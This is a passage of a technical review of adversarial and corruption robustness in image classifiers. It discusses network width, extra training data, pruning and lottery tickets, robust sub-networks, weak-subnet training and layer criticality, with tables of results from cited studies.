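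The required width is impractically large. In Gao and colleagues' theorem, it grows with the sixteenth power of depth and the seventh power of one over the tolerance. Leaving out constants, a depth of two and a tolerance of 0.1 already give a width of over 600 billion. Their proof that the region contains a robust network generally needs a width exponential in d. This is one reason their work does not contradict the finding that lazy training leaves networks fragile, which was proved only for widths below a certain limit. Neither convergence result gives a guarantee for new images.

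Overfitting is benign if a network fits noisy training labels exactly and still has close to the lowest possible test error. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) study this in two-layer networks, using two classes centred on μ and −μ with a small share of wrong labels. Adversarial training drives the robust training loss to zero, and for small enough perturbations the robust test error stays close to the share of wrong labels. Training starts from very small weights, so the first step takes the network out of the lazy regime.

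The main condition is that d is at least a constant times n² log n and a constant times ‖μ‖²n. In so many dimensions, the random parts of different examples are almost at right angles, so memorising one wrong label hardly affects predictions elsewhere. Standard image datasets have far too many images to meet the first bound. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, it allows about 55 training images for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, and about 388 for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million. Wang and colleagues suggest medical data with few patients as a more natural example of this regime. The theorem shows that fitting noisy labels under attack need not be harmful, but continued adversarial training does harm on standard image datasets, as Rice and colleagues' curves show.

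### Unlabelled and generated images

If a lack of data limits robustness, more images should help, even without labels. In the Gaussian example above, the classifier trained on one labelled example correctly classifies more than 9,999 of 10,000 clean inputs. It can therefore label new inputs almost perfectly, and averaging these newly labelled inputs reduces the noise that the attacker exploits.

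Carmon and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to photographs. They used a normally trained classifier to label a large set of unlabelled images, then adversarially trained a second network on these and the original images. Rice and colleagues repeated the method with 500,000 extra images for CIFAR-10, and the ResNet-18's best robust error fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. They report that Carmon and colleagues reached 38.5% with a WideResNet, 4.7 points below Rice and colleagues' early-stopped WideResNet, although the two training set-ups differed.

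With the extra images, robust test error no longer rose steadily during training, but it fluctuated by almost ten percentage points even after training error had settled. Its average over the last epochs was 47.1%, no better than early stopping without the extra data, so choosing a good checkpoint still mattered. Each epoch also took twice as much computation.

Generative models can supply far more images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a WideResNet-70-16 with images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The network held the record until Bartoldson and colleagues' work. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 19 points higher than that of Huang and colleagues' standard network, which was trained with TRADES on the original CIFAR-10 images. Wang, Pang and colleagues' network also had four times as many parameters and was trained differently,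 so the generated images account for only part of the difference.

A network that sees each generated image only once, as in most of Bartoldson and colleagues' runs, has no fixed set of images to memorise. Its error on each new batch therefore measures how well it generalises to other images from the same generator. The remaining gap between this error and its error on real photographs comes from differences between the generated and real images, which may be why image quality has such a strong effect in their scaling laws.

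## Robust sub-networks and the effects of pruning

A network may need many parameters to learn a robust classifier but far fewer to run it afterwards. Researchers can test this by pruning, which removes weights or channels from a network. Their experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- A small robust network exists for the task.
- There is a way to find a small robust network inside a large one.
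- Adversarial training can produce the small network from scratch, without the large one.

Finding a small robust network inside a large one proves that such a network exists, but adversarial training from scratch may never produce it.

### Magnitude pruning, lottery tickets and mask search

A mask is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some of a network's weights and sets the others to zero. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero, so a network with 90% sparsity keeps a tenth of them. Unstructured pruning can remove any individual weight, while structured pruning removes whole filters or channels and leaves an ordinary, smaller network.

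Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. The remaining weights are then usually trained further, or fine-tuned, to compensate for the removal. The assumption can fail when inputs vary by different amounts. A weight of 0.01 on an input that varies by 100 changes the result by 1, while a weight of 0.5 on an input that varies by 0.1 changes it by only 0.05.

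Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether a pruned network could have learned the task alone. Their procedure is:

1. Give a network random initial weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights, for example 20% of those that remain.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved initial values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough, then train it one last time.

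A "winning ticket" is a sub-network that, trained alone from its original initial weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin searched for winning tickets by pruning in rounds, which left about 21% of the weights after seven rounds and about 3.5% after 15. On MNIST, with a network of 266,000 weights, the sub-networks remained at least as accurate as the full network until only about 3.6% of the weights were left. When Frankle and Carbin kept the pruning masks but drew new initial weights, accuracy dropped below the full network's once about 21% were left. They conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more sub-networks with a good starting point. These experiments measured clean accuracy, so they do not show whether winning tickets are robust.

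Mask search leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts only the mask. Each weight gets a score, and the network makes its predictions using only the weights with the highest scores. Gradient descent updates all the scores, including those of weights that are currently switched off, so these weights can be switched back on. A layer of 1,000 weights has about 10¹⁴⁰ possible masks that keep exactly 100 of them.

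### Small robust networks that training from scratch misses

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, pruned networks during adversarial training. Their algorithm keeps two versions of the weights, one trained on perturbed images and the other set to the nearest version that meets the size limit, and penalises the difference between them.

The MNIST experiments used the same series of networks as Mądry and colleagues, in which a scale factor multiplies the number of filters and hidden units. The smallest network has roughly 13,000 weights. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under 40 steps of PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

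| Final scale | Trained from scratch | Pruned from scale 4 | Pruned from scale 8 | Pruned from scale 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 / 11.4 | 96.2 / 89.4 | 97.3 / 92.2 | 96.2 / 87.8 |
| 2 | 11.4 / 11.4 | 97.7 / 91.8 | 98.3 / 93.9 | 98.1 / 90.0 |
| 4 | 98.2 / 91.4 | – | 98.9 / 94.3 | 98.9 / 94.8 |
| 8 | 98.9 / 93.5 | – | – | 99.0 / 95.4 |

A network that answers "1" to every digit gets 11.4% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks had failed in the same way. Ye and colleagues' pruned networks succeeded at the same size as the ones that failed, so the problem was training, not what a small network can represent. The jump in robust accuracy at about 200,000 parameters therefore does not mark the minimum size of a robust MNIST classifier, which weakens Bubeck and Sellke's comparison of that jump with their law.

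Ye and colleagues also trained the smallest network from scratch with seven initialisation methods and several optimisers, ten times each. Only two combinations learned anything, and both were much less accurate than the pruned network. At this size, training from scratch seems extremely unreliable but not impossible.

The researchers did not use AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies may be somewhat too high. But perturbations computed on larger networks fooled the pruned networks less often than direct attacks did, as one would expect if the gradients were informative.

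On CIFAR-10, the advantage of pruning is smaller. The smallest ResNet had 34.4% robust accuracy when trained from scratch and about 38% when pruned from a larger network. A ResNet twice as wide had 42.5% when trained from scratch and about 43% when pruned. Starting from a large network helps most when the small one barely trains from scratch.

To test the lottery-ticket idea, Ye and colleagues gave small networks the initial weights of larger, adversarially trained ones, then adversarially trained the small networks on their own. At the two smallest MNIST scales, six of seven combinations failed. The seventh, a scale-2 network with initial weights from scale 8, reached 90.2% robust accuracy. They conclude that inherited initial weights are not enough, which holds for most of their cases but evidently not all.

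### Pruning with the robust loss

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the robust loss decide which weights to remove. If θ holds the weights of an adversarially trained network and m is a mask, they solve

$$\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\theta\odot m}(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad m \text{ keeping at most } k \text{ weights},$$

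where θ⊙m means the weights with the mask applied. This is the adversarial-training problem with the mask as the variable. The search starts with scores proportional to the trained weights, so large weights have an advantage at first but can lose it. Random starting scores gave much worse results. Full training and fine-tuning take 100 epochs each, and the mask search takes 20.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, both on clean images and under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The full network has 15.3 million parameters, so about 153,000 remain at 99% sparsity.

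| Sparsity | HYDRA | Magnitude pruning | Trained from scratch at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 82.7 / 51.9 |
| 90% | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 74.7 / 45.6 |
| 95% | 78.9 / 48.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 71.5 / 42.3 |
| 99% | 73.2 / 41.7 | 63.2 / 34.1 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

AutoAttack lowered the full network's accuracy to 48.3% and the 95%-sparse HYDRA network's to 44.8%. Pruning therefore lowers accuracy by about three percentage points under either attack, and gradient masking does not seem to explain the result.

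Pruning reduces robust accuracy much more on harder tasks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, HYDRA with 95% sparsity reduced robust accuracy from 32.0% to 21.4%, and magnitude pruning reduced it to 19.6%. Networks with more spare capacity lose less. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet with width factor 10 lost 0.3 points, while one with width factor 4 lost between 1.4 and 2.0, depending on which of the paper's numbers one uses.

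Robustness also depends on whether pruning removes whole filters (structured) or individual weights (unstructured). With HYDRA, removing half of VGG-16's filters lowered robust accuracy from about 51% to 38.0%, a far greater loss than removing 90% of the individual weights. Sparsity figures for structured and unstructured pruning are therefore not comparable.

Sehwag and colleagues also found a fairly robust sub-network in a normally trained VGG-16 that had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They used the robust loss to choose which half of the weights to keep, and left those weights unchanged. The resulting sub-network had 43.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 51.4% for one found by the same search in an adversarially trained network.

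Later work also supports the view that pruning has to take attacks into account. A review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), cites evidence that naive compression may reduce robustness, while methods designed for robustness can preserve it. *S2AP* (2025) adds a step to existing adversarial pruning methods to make the loss less sensitive to small changes in the mask scores. It raises robust accuracy by up to two points and extends adversarial pruning to vision transformers.

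*Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) trains one network to keep its certified accuracy at full size and after pruning. At 50% and 70% sparsity on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it beat HYDRA in every test of certified accuracy. The unpruned baseline still did best, so compression reduced robustness here too. *Two is Better than One* (2025) also concludes that conventional adversarial pruning has not fully resolved the trade-off between capacity and robustness.

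*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks with 80% sparsity were more accurate than dense ones under FGSM and PGD at nearly every attack strength. It tested them on PACS and OfficeHome, two sets of images in different visual styles. However, the comparison changes the training objective as well as the sparsity, because the method chooses weights that work across styles while the dense network had ordinary training. Without a stronger attack, it is also hard to tell whether the sparse networks are more robust or just have gradients that are less useful to the attacks.

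### Robust masks in untrained networks

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, searched for robust sub-networks in untrained networks. They solved the same problem as HYDRA, but with random weights for θ. On CIFAR-10 the search ran for 160 epochs and attacked the current sub-network with seven-step PGD on each batch. Every layer kept the same share of its weights. The best results came from an initialisation in which all the weights in a layer have the same magnitude and differ only in sign.

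They call these sub-networks robust scratch tickets. The table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255.

| Weights kept | ResNet-18 (%) | WideResNet-32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All, adversarially trained | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| 5%, random weights | 45.8 | 48.9 |
| 10%, random weights | 45.3 | 43.9 |
| 20%, random weights | 42.6 | 46.8 |
| 30%, random weights | 45.1 | 48.9 |
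| 50%, random weights | 42.2 | 48.3 |
| 70%, random weights | 42.2 | 44.5 |

The best masks come within a percentage point of the adversarially trained networks' accuracy while keeping only 5% of the weights. Masks that keep most of the weights do worse because they stay close to the original random network. The uneven figures suggest some noise, and the WideResNet's result at 10% looks doubtful because its accuracy hardly changes, at 43.7%, when the perturbation budget rises to 12/255, while the other sub-networks lose three to six points.

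Larger random networks contained better sub-networks of a given size. On ImageNet, with PGD at a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters had 25.5% robust accuracy. A sub-network of a random ResNet-101 with 10.6 million parameters had 26.7%, while one of a random ResNet-50 with 9.4 million had 22.0%.

Fu and colleagues describe this as robustness without any model training. The weights are indeed untrained, but the description is a little misleading because the search uses labelled images, PGD perturbations and gradient descent to adjust one score for every weight in the full network. This is in effect adversarial training of the connections instead of the weight values, and it works almost as well as training the weights. The choice of connections has to be fine-grained, though, because the researchers found no sub-network with decent robustness when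 they could remove only whole channels.

Perturbations computed on one mask often fail on another mask with a different sparsity, even if both use the same random weights. Fu and colleagues therefore proposed switching randomly between six masks when classifying images. For ResNet-18, accuracy under ordinary PGD rose to 63.9%. An adaptive attack that averaged gradients over all the masks reduced it to 57.6%, and AutoAttack, a standard attack, reduced it further to 51.9%. The adaptive attack was therefore probably too weak, and the real benefit of switching may be even smaller than these results suggest.

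### Size needed in training and size needed in use

Fu and colleagues repeated the mask search on trained networks. At the same sparsity, sub-networks from adversarially trained networks were the most robust, followed by those from random networks, then those from normally trained networks. Fu and colleagues suggest that normal training makes a network's internal features sensitive to small changes. In a ResNet-18, random noise shifted the last convolutional layer's output much more after normal training than after adversarial training.

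A comparison of two procedures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has been used to argue that over-parameterisation during adversarial training is necessary for decent robustness. The first procedure trained all the weights adversarially and then searched for a mask. The second searched for a mask over random weights and then adversarially trained only the weights that the mask kept. The first gave more robust sub-networks at every sparsity.

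This comparison tests whether it is better to train the weights before or after choosing the mask. It does not isolate over-parameterisation, because both procedures used the full network at some stage. Even the search over random weights adjusted a score for every weight. "Necessary" is also too strong, because fine-tuning the scratch tickets gave decent robustness as well. For masks that kept 1% to 20% of the weights, fine-tuning changed robust accuracy by −0.2 to 3.5 points across the networks and datasets tested.

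Ye and colleagues ran a better test, keeping the final size fixed and varying the size of the starting network. On MNIST, starting with a larger network produced a fairly robust classifier, while starting with a smaller one produced a useless classifier. On CIFAR-10, however, the smallest ResNet ended at about 38% whether pruning started from a network twice as wide or 16 times as wide. Extra parameters during training can thus be very helpful, but a modest surplus may be enough.

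The universal law of robustness limits which functions a network can represent, so it concerns the size of the network in use. Experiments that train dense networks of different widths instead measure how large a network needs to be during training. Mądry and colleagues' threshold was at least 15 times higher than the size at which Ye and colleagues' pruned networks still worked.

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, apply an existing theorem to the claim that small robust networks exist inside large ones. For any target network of depth ℓ and width w with bounded weights, a random network of depth 2ℓ whose weights take only two values very probably contains a sub-network that approximates the target to within ε. Here ε is an error in the output, not a perturbation budget. The random network's width must be of order

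$$\frac{\ell\,w^{3/2}}{\varepsilon}+\ell\,w\log\frac{\ell\,w}{\delta},$$

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. If the approximation holds on corrupted or perturbed images too, the sub-network inherits the target's robustness wherever its score gaps are large compared with ε. But for ℓ = 3, w = 100 and ε = 0.1, the leading term alone is 30,000, without constants. The theorem, as stated, also says nothing about how to find the mask or how few weights it can keep.

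### Pruned networks on corrupted images

Pruning can do harm that does not show up in average clean accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet at each of several sparsities, using gradual magnitude pruning, which removes small weights in stages during training. For each class, they tested whether its accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images whose most frequent prediction differed between the pruned and unpruned networks.

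| Compression | Clean accuracy (%) | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Images with a changed prediction (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.5 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.9 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.0 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.6 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.5 | 119 | 2,093 |

The last two rows concern quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits instead of removing them. Hooker and colleagues tested each class at a 5% significance level, so about 50 classes would pass by chance. The results for 30% sparsity and 16-bit weights are therefore close to what chance would produce, but those for high sparsity are not.

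The images whose predictions changed after pruning were difficult even for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly. People who reviewed a sample judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label and 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of other images in each case. But visible corruption was no more common among them (about 14% in both groups), so poor image quality alone does not explain which images in the clean test set are vulnerable to pruning.

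Hooker and colleagues found that pruned networks lost more accuracy than unpruned ones on ImageNet-C, especially at high sparsity. Diffenderfer and colleagues put the drop at up to 40%. Hooker and colleagues measured the drop relative to the unpruned network's accuracy on the same corruption, so a fall from 20% to 12% would count as 40%. In *Lost in Pruning* (2021), Liebenwein and colleagues reported similar losses for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C with other pruning methods.

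Diffenderfer and colleagues suspected that these losses came from the way the networks had been pruned. They tested six pruning methods on five architectures, at sparsities from 50% to 95%, with five runs of each. They trained all the networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the pruned ones with dense networks of the same architecture.

| Type of method | How it works | Effect on CIFAR-10-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
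| Traditional | Prune once after training and fine-tune, or prune gradually during training | Losses, mainly at high sparsity |
| Rewinding | Prune in rounds, restarting the learning-rate schedule and sometimes the weights each time | Consistent, moderate gains |
| Mask search | Choose connections in a random network, with or without reducing the weights to two values | Larger gains, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy |

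They saw the same order when they added wave patterns of a single frequency to the images, as Yin and colleagues had done. At 80% sparsity, mask search reduced a convolutional network's error by up to 50 percentage points at some frequencies, while traditional pruning raised it by up to 10 points at others.

### Explaining the conflicting results

The pruning method explains much of the disagreement. Diffenderfer and colleagues reproduced Hooker and colleagues' result on another dataset, finding losses with gradual magnitude pruning, before they found methods that avoid those losses. Sparsity affects the size of the losses but does not determine whether pruning helps or hurts, since rewinding still helped at 95% sparsity.

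The method is probably not the whole explanation. Learning-rate rewinding raised accuracy in Diffenderfer and colleagues' tests, and they cite the same earlier work for it as for one of Liebenwein and colleagues' methods. A ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 parameters, so it may have had too little spare capacity. This would fit Diffenderfer and colleagues' finding that larger starting networks gave more robust sub-networks with mask search at high sparsity.

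ImageNet is also a harder task than CIFAR-10. In Hooker and colleagues' tests, pruning to 90% sparsity significantly affected two of CIFAR-10's ten classes but 637 of ImageNet's 1,000. HYDRA's losses were also much larger on ImageNet. Diffenderfer and colleagues' main results are for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, so they do not show that rewinding or mask search would prevent the losses on ImageNet-C.

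Rewinding also requires far more training than a single run. Removing 20% of the weights per round, as Frankle and Carbin did on MNIST, takes about 14 rounds to reach 95% sparsity, each with a full training run. Some of the gain from rewinding may therefore come from longer training rather than from removing weights.

Data augmentation accounts for much of Diffenderfer and colleagues' best scores. Their most accurate single network, a WideResNet with 96% sparsity trained with AugMix, had 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. A dense ResNeXt trained with AugMix was more than two percentage points less accurate, but its architecture also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pruning. Augmentation cannot explain why the studies disagree about whether pruning helps or harms robustness, since each compared pruned and dense networks with similar training data.

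Six pruned networks together reached 92.75%. Three of them had been trained with Gaussian noise, one of the corruptions in the test. The system chose which networks to use by examining batches of 100 test images, so images with similar corruption need to arrive together.

Quantisation shows that resistance to attacks and to corruptions can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) describes an earlier ImageNet study in which networks with fewer bits per weight withstood adversarial attacks better but natural corruptions worse. (Gradient masking is a possible reason for the better results under attack, because rounding can make gradients less useful.)

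*Frequency Composition for Compressed and Domain-Adaptive Neural Networks* (2025) reports that ResNet-18's average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 22.4% at full precision and 16.3% with 2-bit weights. Under Gaussian noise, it fell from 10.6% to 4.2%. With the paper's method, which adapts to the test images, the 2-bit network reached 31.5%, compared with 33.9% for the full-precision network with its best adaptation method. Much of the accuracy lost to 2-bit weights therefore seems recoverable if suitable test images are available for adaptation.

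## Weak sub-networks and vulnerable layers

Guo and colleagues asked whether the many sub-networks that perform badly make the whole network fragile, whereas pruning researchers look for the few that perform well.

Researchers drew 1,000 random sub-networks from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each kept about 70% of the paths in every block and 70% of the channels in every layer, with no retraining. (A ResNet block has two paths, its convolutional layers and the shortcut around them.) On clean images, more than half of the sub-networks had an accuracy below 20%, compared with about 75% for a full ResNet-50. Both the sub-networks and the full network did much worse under Gaussian noise or an adversarial attack.

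Guo and colleagues also compared normal training, dropout and two versions of their own method. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, so each step trains a different sub-network. On perturbed images, networks with more accurate sub-networks were also more accurate as a whole. They concluded that weak sub-networks are partly responsible for the lack of robustness. In their view, a sub-network's accuracy indicates how well its parameters have been trained, so training should concentrate on weak sub-networks.

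### Enhancing weak subnets

Their method, enhancing weak subnets (EWS), uses a second, smaller network to find weak sub-networks. This controller goes through the main network in order and chooses which paths to keep in each block and which channels to keep in each layer. Let π_θ(α) be the probability that a controller with parameters θ chooses sub-network α, and let R(α) be the accuracy of α on the current batch of images. The controller's objective is

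$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\alpha)\big].$$

Keeping or dropping a channel is a yes-or-no choice, so accuracy has no gradient with respect to it. The controller learns by policy gradient instead, which needs only the accuracies of C sampled sub-networks:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\eta}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}R(\alpha_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\alpha_i),$$

where η is the step size. Suppose that the controller samples two sub-networks with accuracies of 60% and 20%. The update pushes against both choices, but three times as hard against the better one, so the weaker one becomes more likely. (The published algorithm has a plus sign here, which would make the controller look for strong sub-networks. It is presumably a misprint.)

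The main network M then trains on the loss

$$\mathcal L(x,y)=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(M(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha(x),M(x)\big).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is a distillation loss, which pulls the sub-network's class probabilities towards those of the full network. Guo and colleagues found that this worked better than training the sub-network on the true labels. The two networks share weights, so strengthening the sub-network also changes the full network.

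Training alternates between the two networks:

1. At every tenth step, sample several sub-networks from the controller, measure their accuracy on the current batch and update the controller.
2. At every step, sample one sub-network from the controller.
3. Update the main network's weights to lower the combined loss on the batch.

The controller needs regular updates because a sub-network may stop being weak after the weights change. Clean test error rose noticeably when updates were more than ten steps apart. The best value of λ was 1, and sub-networks that kept 50% or 70% of the network usually worked best. Guo and colleagues suspect that much smaller sub-networks differ so much from the full network that the second term disrupts training, and that much larger ones leave that term little to correct.

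They put the extra training time at about 3%. This is plausible for adversarial training, where each update already includes ten attack steps. For normal training, a pass through a sub-network with 70% of the channels should take about half as much computation as a full pass, so the figure may include only the controller's overhead.

For adversarial training, PGD perturbs the images to fool the full network. The controller then searches for sub-networks with low accuracy on these images, and the distillation loss uses the same images. PGD therefore never targets the sub-networks themselves.

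### Results on corrupted and attacked images

The table gives Guo and colleagues' results for ResNet-50. The CIFAR figures are percentage errors, and the ImageNet-C figures are mCE.

| Test set and training augmentation | Without EWS | With dropout | With EWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, standard | 26.46 | 26.17 | 24.94 |
| CIFAR-10-C, AutoAugment | 16.19 | 16.04 | 14.31 |
| CIFAR-10-C, AugMix | 13.57 | 13.44 | 10.80 |
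| CIFAR-100-C, standard | 50.76 | 50.43 | 49.08 |
| CIFAR-100-C, AugMix | 38.28 | 37.97 | 35.24 |
| ImageNet-C, standard | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet-C, AugMix | 68.4 | – | 67.5 |
| ImageNet-C, DeepAugment | 60.4 | – | 58.7 |

For CIFAR-100-C with standard augmentation, the paper reports an error of 40.08% with EWS, but the 1.68-point improvement listed beside it implies 49.08%. In the last row, the 15 corruption scores average 57.7, but the paper gives 58.7, so one of those figures must also be wrong.

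EWS helped in every row without training on any of the test corruptions. With standard augmentation on CIFAR-10, clean error also fell, from 5.32% to 4.44%, so more than half of the 1.52-point gain on corrupted images may reflect better overall accuracy. With AugMix, clean error fell by only 0.59 points and corruption error by 2.77, so most of that gain is specific to corrupted images. On ImageNet-C the gains are small and uneven, and with standard augmentation EWS slightly increased the error under snow, brightness and contrast changes.

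Guo and colleagues point out that their 2.77-point gain with AugMix is larger than the 1.50 points they attribute to Diffenderfer and colleagues' pruned networks. But the best of those pruned networks was more accurate on CIFAR-10-C (91.2%, compared with 89.2%). The two methods started from different architectures, so neither comparison shows which method is better.

EWS also helped against attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. Guo and colleagues combined it with five forms of adversarial training on three architectures, and error under AutoAttack fell in all 15 comparisons, by 0.64 to 1.17 points. The gains were about one point for an 18-layer ResNet and smaller for two WideResNets. Gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small compared with the effect of more data. For the largest WideResNet, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to one of the methods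 lowered the error by 3.2 points, compared with 0.7 for EWS.

### Whether weak sub-networks cause fragility

The low accuracy of random sub-networks may be a poor measure of how well their weights have been trained. If a network was never trained with 30% of its channels missing, removing them can make it fail simply because the inputs to its units no longer match the stored batch-normalisation statistics. Suppose a unit sums 100 channels with an average value of 0.1, so its input is usually about 10. Without 30 of them, the input is about 7. If the stored mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, batch normalisation then outputs −3 instead of 0, the same kind of mismatch that fog can cause. This mismatch can occur in every layer at once, even if each remaining channel detects its feature perfectly.

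A network can also be fragile without having weak sub-networks. Replacing every channel of a fragile network with ten identical copies, and dividing the weights applied to them by ten, leaves the network's function unchanged, so it is just as fragile. But a random sub-network now keeps about seven copies of each channel and, once the change of scale is corrected, works almost as well as the whole. Conversely, adding two channels with large outputs that cancel exactly leaves a robust network robust, although removing just one of them would ruin it. Weak sub-networks therefore cannot determine robustness by themselves. Strengthening them during training may still lead to more robust weights.

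Guo and colleagues tested this by changing how they selected the sub-networks to strengthen, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

| Sub-networks strengthened | Clean error (%) | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.32 | 26.46 |
| Chosen at random | 4.49 | 25.81 |
| Channels and paths with the smallest weights | 4.37 | 25.45 |
| Chosen by the controller | 4.12 | 24.94 |

The order supports their hypothesis, because choosing small weights is a rough way to find weaker sub-networks. But random selection gives 43% of the controller's gain on corrupted images. The controller's advantage on clean images is uncertain, since EWS has an error of 4.44% in the main results, almost the same as random selection. The tables also do not show how much results vary between training runs.

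Dropout lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C by 0.29 points, while distillation into random sub-networks lowered it by 0.65. Some of the benefit of EWS may therefore come from the distillation loss, which makes the network produce consistent outputs when parts of it are missing. AugMix's consistency penalty works in a similar way.

The dropout results also weaken the correlation. Guo and colleagues say that dropout reduced the accuracy of both the sub-networks and the full ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise. But in their ImageNet-C results, dropout lowered the corruption error for Gaussian noise from 80 to 77. The two tests may have used different noise levels, but the comparison covers only four training methods, so it depends heavily on each one.

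A better experiment would use the same distillation loss and sub-network size throughout, and strengthen weak, random or strong sub-networks in separate training runs. Reversing the controller's objective would find the strong ones. Weak sub-networks disagree more with the full network and so produce a larger penalty, so λ would have to be adjusted to equalise the average penalty across conditions. If strengthening weak sub-networks still gave the most robust networks at equal clean accuracy over several runs, weakness would probably be the reason. If the differences disappeared, EWS would be better understood as a general consistency penalty. Re-estimating each sub-network's batch-normalisation statistics before testing it would also show how much of its weakness is an artefact of mismatched statistics.

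Wu et al. (2025) report in *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training* that dynamic sparse training, which removes and regrows connections as the network learns, gave better robustness to corruptions than dense training when 10% to 50% of the connections were missing. This does not test EWS, but it suggests that varying the active part of a network can improve robustness without a search for weak sub-networks.

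### Layers that can be reset

Guo and colleagues also damaged the ResNet-50 one block at a time, removing a random half of the block's paths and channels and leaving the other blocks intact. Clean ImageNet error rose most for blocks just after downsampling, which reduces the height and width of the network's internal image, and least for the last two blocks. EWS reduced the error whichever block was damaged.

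Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, found a similar pattern when they reset one layer of a trained network to its random initial weights and measured accuracy without retraining. They called the layer ambient if accuracy hardly changed and critical if accuracy collapsed. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, only the first layer was critical. The other layers became less sensitive to resetting as the network got wider. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not predict whether it was critical.

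In ResNets, the critical blocks were mostly at the start of each stage, where the image size changes. Most blocks have a shortcut that copies their input unchanged, so later layers still receive a usable signal if the block's convolutional layers are reset. At the start of a stage, the shortcut has to transform the input to match the output size.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' test error in per cent. "Other blocks" means all the blocks except the first in each stage.

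| Network and dataset | Fully trained | One other block reset (average) | Other blocks never trained | Other blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

Resetting a block does less damage in the deeper network and on the easier dataset, as one would expect if larger networks have more spare capacity. (These networks had no batch normalisation or weight decay, so their errors are higher than usual, but the pattern was still clear when Zhang and colleagues added both.)

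Layers that tolerate being reset individually usually do not tolerate being reset together. Resetting all the ambient layers at once gave poor results in deeper networks, although carefully chosen groups of up to half the layers could be reset. This makes the poor accuracy of Guo and colleagues' random sub-networks harder to interpret. Their procedure alters every layer at once, so a sub-network may perform poorly even if the network would tolerate each change separately.

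Most of these tests measured clean error, which shows what a layer contributes to ordinary accuracy but not to robustness. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) turned sensitivity to resetting into a measure that helps explain why some architectures generalise better than others, but this too concerns ordinary generalisation. Zhang and colleagues ran one test under attack, randomly swapping trained blocks for untrained ones during classification. In one small ResNet, this raised accuracy from 12.8% to 71.2% under FGSM, but only from 0.3% to 9.7% under PGD. They warn that an attack designed for random networks might break this defence completely.

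### Layers that matter for robust accuracy

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, measured how much each layer matters under attack. (This is a different group from Zhu, Liu and colleagues, who studied width and depth.) If 𝓡 is the loss on adversarially perturbed images and θᵢ holds the weights of layer i, the layer's robust criticality is

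$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le 0.1\|\theta_i\|}\ \mathcal R(\theta_i+\Delta)-\mathcal R(\theta_i),$$

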